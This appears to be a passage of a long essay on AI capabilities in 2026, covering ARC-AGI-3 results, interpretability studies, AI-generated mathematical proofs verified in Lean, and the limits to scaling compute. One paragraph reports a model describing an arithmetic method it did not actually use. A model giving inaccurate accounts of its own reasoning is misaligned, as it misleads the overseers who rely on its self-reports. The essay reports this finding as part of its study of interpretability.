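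ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, with the hidden games split evenly between tests run by ARC Prize and its competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for each completed level is

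(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. A model could finish every level and still score only 7.8% if it needed about 3.6 times as many actions as people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and uses the median number of actions among those who completed the level. It leaves out people who failed, so the standard is somewhat higher than the performance of a typical player.

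Scores rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result on ARC Prize's hidden games as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol held the record. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

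The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the later models' scores in the standard setup.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
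|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same setup, still an eightfold rise in two months. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize turned off the model's reasoning setting.

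But the adapter gives the model memory without giving it any information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter is arguably the closer match to the human test. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and even the best current model falls short of that standard.

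### What the ARC scores show about generalisation

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

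Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for the objects, their positions and the order of its planned moves. When ARC Prize also let it write and run code, it built small programs for each game. In a maze with moving guards, for example, it wrote programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. A system that had memorised sequences of moves would not need such programs.

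The result is evidence against the view that scaled LLMs can handle only situations close to their training data. It is weaker evidence against the need for new learning methods, because an action count measures only the experience a model gains during the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account what the system knew beforehand, and Astra started with far more text and practice than any person. A model may need few actions in a new game because it has already trained on thousands of others.

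A model can be familiar with a type of test even when the test's games are hidden. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the ARC puzzles' numbering scheme for colours in its reasoning, though nobody had told it the scheme. Its training data probably included many ARC puzzles, which wouldn't give it the answer to a hidden puzzle but would make the format and the usual kinds of rule familiar.

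Simple leaks of the hidden puzzles can't explain much of the progress, however, because entrants in ARC Prize's competition do well without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an openly available model scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The model learned each ARC-AGI-3 game only by testing ideas in short bursts of moves and writing down which rules it had confirmed or ruled out, and it played the games in nine hours on a single graphics card.

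Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Frieder's result suggests that most of this difference may be temporary.

Even a model with a perfect score has been tested on only a narrow kind of novelty. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside them. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model can match people's efficiency without forming the same abstractions. A player who thinks a key opens the red door and one who thinks it opens the nearest door will make the same moves until the red door is no longer the nearest. To find out which rule a model has learned, a tester would have to change the game partway through and see how quickly the model adjusts.

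### A solver without neural networks

The ARC puzzles also let researchers test the case for symbols. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot looks for a short program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It prefers candidates that are both short and accurate, and we can write this preference as

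cost = length of the program + information needed to correct its mistakes.

A 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colours takes about 332 bits to record square by square. If a 60-bit program produces three such grids exactly, it replaces nearly 1,000 bits of data, so it probably expresses the rule rather than matching the grids by coincidence. AlexNot improves its candidate programs by evolutionary search, altering promising ones and keeping the better results. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as counting and movement, guide which changes it tries.

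AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time and cost $0.000035. The winner of the 2025 competition, a neural system called NVARC, scored 24.03% on private puzzles at about $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so we can't attribute the whole difference between 24% and 32% to AlexNot.

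Marcus would expect a combination of neural and symbolic methods to beat either alone, and this result fits that expectation. If adding symbolic search to a strong neural solver made no difference, that would count against his view. AlexNot also shows that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can be solved without a large network or much computation. Faisal reports that a neural network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the leaderboard. If such small systems can solve a third of the puzzles, solving them isn't by itself strong evidence of general intelligence.

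But LLMs have since done far better than AlexNot, partly by using symbols. Frieder's agents write and test a program for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Zeng and colleagues had existing LLMs write each ARC-AGI-3 game's rules as a program, compare its predictions with what happened, and plan inside it. This method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%, although the researchers replayed low-scoring games with more reasoning time and kept the better score. Case and Danger can fairly say that explicit programs helped, and Sutton's supporters can reply that a scaled network wrote them. The results count against the view that symbols are unnecessary and the view that people have to design them.

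### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can also directly examine what a network has learned. Transformer calls the evidence from the Othello and New York networks mixed. The studies of these networks both looked for a world model but used different methods.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on 20 million computer-generated Othello games. Only 0.01% of its moves were illegal. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with that move. Only 0.02% of that network's moves were illegal, so memorised games can't explain the result.

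They then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when the activity came from an untrained network. Even an accurate probe may find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the internal activity as if a disc had changed colour. The network mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that its representation of the board was affecting its choices.

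In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan and reconstructed the map that the networks' directions implied. The map included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. These faults mattered when the route changed, and random detours at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

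Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, and their results help reconcile the two studies. A network trained on random games passed nearly all their tests for a coherent world model, while one trained only on championship games did badly. Training on random routes through New York also produced a better map than training on the shortest routes. Good players rarely enter strange positions and good drivers rarely take wrong turns, so records of their games and trips omit many possible situations. Supporters of scaling can see this as a reason to collect more varied data, and Silver and Sutton as a reason to let agents explore.

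Both studies used small networks built for a single task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined an LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it represented "Texas" internally before answering "Austin". When they replaced the internal activity for Texas with that for California, it answered "Sacramento", which showed that it was combining two facts rather than recalling a stored answer to the whole question.

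When the same model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum and another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Its actual method goes beyond recall, because it works for sums the model has never seen, but it isn't the general rule that would work for numbers of any length.

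Sutskever's detective-novel argument implies that networks that predict better should have more coherent internal models. If larger networks predicted better but still failed when someone closed a street, that would count against his argument. LeCun doubts that networks can learn an adequate world model from text, and he would have to reconsider if a text-trained LLM passed such tests in many unrelated subjects.

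### Jagged intelligence

The unevenness that Mitchell warns about is called jagged intelligence. A system with jagged intelligence does some tasks extremely well but fails at others that seem similar or easier, so its success on one test is a poor predictor of its success on another.

Some of the newest models still score very differently on tests that look alike. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

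A large gain on one test may not carry over to others. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general intelligence. Yet Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup.

Some apparent weaknesses come from how people run the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks of points and lines, but did badly at ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to lost memory. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

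If scaling is enough, the remaining gaps in models' abilities should close without separate work on each one. Critics expect developers to close the gaps they know about while new tests keep revealing others. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a game-based test, fit both accounts. The leading models scored almost nothing when it appeared and nearly 100% within six months. They may have become more capable in general, or their developers may have trained them on similar games.

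ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize hopes to release in early 2027, could help to distinguish between these explanations. According to Faisal, its tasks will require models to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. The most informative scores will come from models fully trained before anyone outside ARC Prize had seen the format. High scores from those models would be strong evidence of generalisation, while scores that start near zero and rise only in later models would not rule out the critics' explanation.

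## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about search and understanding

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of generalisation than puzzles. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found, and experts had worked on some of these problems for decades. Mathematicians can also check an answer more conclusively than people in almost any other field. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, so we can ask whether they did it by searching on a huge scale or by forming new concepts.

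Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes out every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from an earlier result.

### The results

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is about maps that move points according to polynomials, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. Here the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes the first. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) explains that, according to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose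 determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge's counterexample is a polynomial map of three-dimensional space with a constant non-zero determinant but no polynomial inverse.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Finding it was much harder. A rough count shows why Tao doubted that brute force could have found it. Three polynomials of degree at most five, in three variables, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to try.

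On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of the roughly 4,000 it tried. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

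A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. The hypothesis is that a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than √x, ignoring slowly growing factors. For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the formula is off by at most about 10²⁰. One of OpenAI's October results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had already limited the error to about x^(7/8), or 10³⁵ in this example.

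Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months and released it on 20 November. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean. It has no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish one.

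The proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Number theorists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, not one with altered definitions. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

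Lean code sometimes proves less than people assume. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, looked at 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. A paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with Lean code for a lesser result in it. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Aaronson observed that by late November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

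### Search with an old technique, and a new construction

The clearest case of search in 2026 concerns elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5, and a geometric rule turns this solution into infinitely many others. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all its infinite families of solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

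By 2024 people had found a curve of rank at least 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31, and Claude took only days to beat the old record, according to Bischoff in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November searchers had checked roughly 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work about as well. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and the record holders Quanta interviewed see no sign of the new idea that would settle the question.

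OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks different. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. Work on it uses codes that spread a message over a long string, so that a few random checks can expose a bad string. One well-known code, the long code, turns a message of k bits into 2^(2^k) bits, which is more than four billion for a five-bit message. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the AI proof uses neither this code nor a more compact version called the short code. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she described the proof's code as a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction.

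She wrote this first reaction on the night of the release, and she found the paper almost impossible to read. Still, she was well placed to recognise a familiar method, and she had expected a proof to use a more natural code.

Moshkovitz's judgement doesn't rule out search, since the model may have tried and rejected many constructions, as mathematicians do. But the elliptic curve searches covered a space that Elkies had defined, whereas the Unique Games proof needed an object that wasn't in the literature. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, the kind of answer we might expect from trying one case after another. Most of the others are proofs about infinitely many cases, so the model had to find an argument.

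Some of those arguments seem to combine known ideas in new ways. The paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Another proof concerns whether any algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Researchers had been stuck on this question because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a suitable kind of formula. Leech and colleagues note that the AI proof does not need such a definition. Human mathematicians would get credit for originality for either result.

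The Riemann proof is harder to judge. Alpöge traces it to a method by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar theorem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on repeated zeros, which can be detected with derivatives. For example, the polynomial (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1, and its derivative is zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivative. In the statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that he and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts to study primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

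When Marcus (2026) wrote *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. Alpöge says that it contains new ideas, including simple ones from Fourier analysis. Number theorists can't say how much of the argument is new until they extract it from the code. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought, on very early evidence, that the proof drew on the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with the study of symmetry.

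### Did the models need Lean?

Marcus had replied to OpenAI's October release within a day. OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained the model, whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or iterated with Lean, or how often the model failed. Marcus argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that without those details, it was unclear whether the system was a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works only where a computer can verify the answers.

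If the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, it produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten. OpenAI published ten of its prompts and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it has not disclosed how it trained the model.

The release suggests that the model could find some of the proofs without Lean. Many of the papers came without complete Lean code, and OpenAI said it would add more code as it obtained it. If the model had built each proof step by step in Lean, the finished code would have existed before the paper.

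An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without internet access, code or other tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former medallists graded the proofs. The Decoder also reported that Alex Wei, one of the researchers, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more compute at answer time, not a method specific to mathematics. Olympiad problems are far easier than open research problems, but the result shows that a language model can write long, valid arguments without a proof checker.

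Lean may still have been important in training, because it can check millions of practice proofs automatically, whereas no program can check legal advice that way. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest when applied to how the model learned, which OpenAI hasn't explained.

The Riemann proof depended on Lean much more directly. No one had read its 250,000 pages, so no one would have believed it if Lean hadn't checked it. Marcus points out that it also depended on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, spent years writing. The proof is a good example of what the neurosymbolic combination he favours can do.

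### How much the human contributed

In November Marcus also argued that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Alpöge's statement supports part of this. The human contribution came mostly at the start, in deciding what to try. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

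An earlier attempt also fits Marcus's account. By August, Anthropic had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis describes. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work only afterwards.

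That result and OpenAI's October release show that AI didn't always need guidance to do research mathematics. Most of the October results came from one prompt and a few hours of computation, with no mathematician suggesting the next step. People still chose the problems, and mathematicians had already stated them precisely. The prompt may also have contained useful advice, and only ten prompts are public. OpenAI also says its quasi-Riemann hypothesis result didn't come from the standard procedure. Marcus is probably right about the Riemann proof, but it doesn't follow that AI needs an expert's help to solve an open problem.

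Models have also needed less guidance over time. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes OpenAI's work on First Proof, an earlier set of research problems, as a "chaotic sprint" in which people steered the model. By July, OpenAI was using a simple prompting strategy instead.

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he considers an impressive use of brute force that led to little outside chess. The comparison fits the elliptic curve records better than the proofs. Deep Blue was built for one game, while the Jacobian counterexample came from a general-purpose language model. In October a single model produced results in most broad areas of mathematics, which is at least evidence of transfer between them.

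### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without showing why. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) recounts Buzzard saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them themselves, which will probably take years.

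Aaronson's case for human understanding is partly practical. In October he argued that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of results could use them to do new things, some of practical value. With the Riemann hypothesis, for example, the larger benefit would come from a method that also works on other problems. Learning that the hypothesis is true adds relatively little, because mathematicians had long assumed it and worked out the consequences, and Aaronson notes that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis already had most of the same implications for number theory.

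Aaronson makes an exception for the possibility that people might also leave AI to understand and apply the ideas. This has begun to happen on a small scale. Four other papers in the October release cite the one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the proof about equations with solutions in fractions relies on two other results from the release. AI can evidently build on mathematics that people haven't absorbed. Human understanding may therefore be unnecessary for producing more theorems, but people will still need it to decide which theorems they want.

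The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, go further and deny that a certified answer is a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use, and they argue that a real solution needs both. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding its main ideas. The dispute is partly about the word "solution", since a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that it is true whether or not anyone could follow the proof. But the distinction does identify a new situation, in which mathematicians know that a theorem holds and have no idea how to extend it.

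*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, says that believing a Lean-checked result without studying the proof is basically an appeal to authority. Mathematicians already rely on authority when they cite a long paper that only its referees have read closely. Several independent checkers are arguably a better authority than two tired referees, but neither gives the person citing the result any insight into it.

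A written paper doesn't always solve this problem. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A study that Torres summarises found that the paper and the proof don't correspond, so a mathematician who reads the paper is not studying the argument that Lean checked.

Tao has a related worry about AI solving problems before people can learn from them. In September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. An answer would make little difference to weather forecasts, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. The problem's value to mathematicians lay largely in the methods they would have to invent to solve it.

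AI proofs can be readable, however. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked the proof within two weeks of its release. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and two colleagues published a readable, heavily AI-assisted proof about the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluid flow.

The length of the Riemann proof is also a poor guide to how complicated its main idea is. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to include proofs of all the modern number theory it uses that Mathlib lacks. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively. If a model could reduce it to a hundred pages that number theorists could follow, that would be good evidence that the model had grasped the idea, because it would have to separate the essential steps from the rest.

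### Beyond problems with checkable answers

The proofs are strong evidence against the view that large language models can only repeat or slightly vary what people have written. They also show that engineers don't need a theory of how mathematicians find new mathematics to build a system that finds it. We can't conclude much from them about sample efficiency, since we don't know how much mathematics and practice the models needed to become this good.

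Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. He says people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the sign to watch for. That makes it less convincing to suggest, as sceptics could before November, that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. But it doesn't show that AI will also succeed at work that no one can test.

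Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that testing matters but disagree about how much important work can be tested. A computer can measure within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster. A drug trial takes years and costs a lot, so a model gets far less practice. It may never become clear whether a lawyer negotiated the best possible contract, because nobody sees what the other side would have accepted.

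Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether a question is worth asking, a definition will prove useful or an explanation is clear. The explanations in the October papers were much weaker than the proofs. The system behind the Unique Games paper proved a major conjecture correctly, with a Lean certificate for the main theorem, but explained the proof very badly. Moshkovitz complained that the paper cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why they applied.

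This is what we would expect if training on checkable answers improves only what the checker measures. But a simpler explanation may be that OpenAI didn't ask its model for clear writing. According to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer, someone named Lance, presumably the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. One way to find out would be to give mathematicians AI-written explanations of a new proof and see whether they can then solve a related problem. This would test understanding fairly directly, but each trial would take an expert days or weeks, while a computer can check many practice proofs in that time.

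## Whether the gains from scaling can continue

Supporters and critics of scaling mostly agree that next year's models will do better on benchmarks than this year's. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether more compute will keep delivering gains from the question of whether those gains lead to general intelligence. The puzzles and proofs of 2026 are mainly relevant to the question about general intelligence. Whether the gains continue depends more on how many chips factories can make, who will pay for them and how efficiently developers use them to train better models.

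### Capability and compute since 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

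The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's 137, it would have been only about 167 by then. Progress had clearly not slowed by late 2026. It may have sped up, but one model is weak evidence for that.

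The index's units are arbitrary, but steady gains on it have required exponential growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then each 14-point gain has come with a tenfold increase.

The index also covers only what benchmarks test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. A model could gain many points on the index without improving much at real work or learning from experience.

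Growth in compute has already slowed. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity that new AI chips add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They see some evidence of further slowing since then, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The largest training runs have grown faster than this, about fourfold a year over the past decade. If both rates continued, the share of new chips needed for the largest run would multiply by 1.6 each year. If that share were 2% today, it would reach 100% in a little over eight years.

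### Text, power and money

A shortage of text may be the first limit on scaling. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that LLMs will use up the available high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Under the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much text, and a larger network can only partly make up for a shortage.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of text fairly smoothly by having models generate their own data by acting in simulations and the real world. This works best in fields where answers can be checked, so the shortage could make progress more uneven without stopping it. There is little sign of the shortage yet at OpenAI, where pretraining loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3.

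Power limits how many chips a company can run in one place. Epoch's ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. Epoch expects no site with meaningfully greater capacity until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the earlier trend by early 2028, according to posts reproduced in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

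Running at that power all year, Colossus 2 would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, or 0.03% of the roughly 30,000 that the world generates annually. A site ten times as large would use about 0.3%. The world therefore generates enough electricity for one or two more tenfold increases, and the difficulty is delivering so much of it to one site on time. A thousandfold increase would take more than a quarter of the world's supply, unless chips became much more efficient.

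Money looks like a tighter limit. Sarma and colleagues put spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, $300 billion would become $29 trillion in five years, close to the annual output of the American economy.

Individual laboratories have a little more room to scale, because they don't yet use most of the world's AI compute. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, You (2026) expects that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share over the next few years. After that, You argues, continued scaling would require an economic transformation in which AI does enough of the economy's work to pay for its own growth. Whether scaling can continue therefore depends partly on how useful earlier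 AI systems turn out to be.

If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. At the rates Genewein and colleagues use, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year (1.5 × 3), so a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of a year. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if compute grew more slowly.

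### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs little new text, so it looked like a way around the data limit. In October 2025, Ord calculated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale.

The calculation starts from two charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. Both plot the model's score on a mathematics contest against compute, which seems to rise about a hundredfold in each. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% as the model used more compute to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep, so multiplying that compute by r helps as much as multiplying answering compute by √r. Matching a hundredfold increase in answering compute therefore takes 10,000 times as much compute for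 reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times the answering compute to get the same benefit as one of those steps. By the square-root rule, getting it through reinforcement learning would take 1,000², or a million, times the reinforcement learning compute.

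Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning (RL) compute because they started from almost nothing. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimated that another millionfold increase from there would take five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

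A plausible cause of reinforcement learning's inefficiency is that a single grade for a long answer gives a model little to learn from. Ord estimates that it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. The gap may be even wider per dollar, since Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining.

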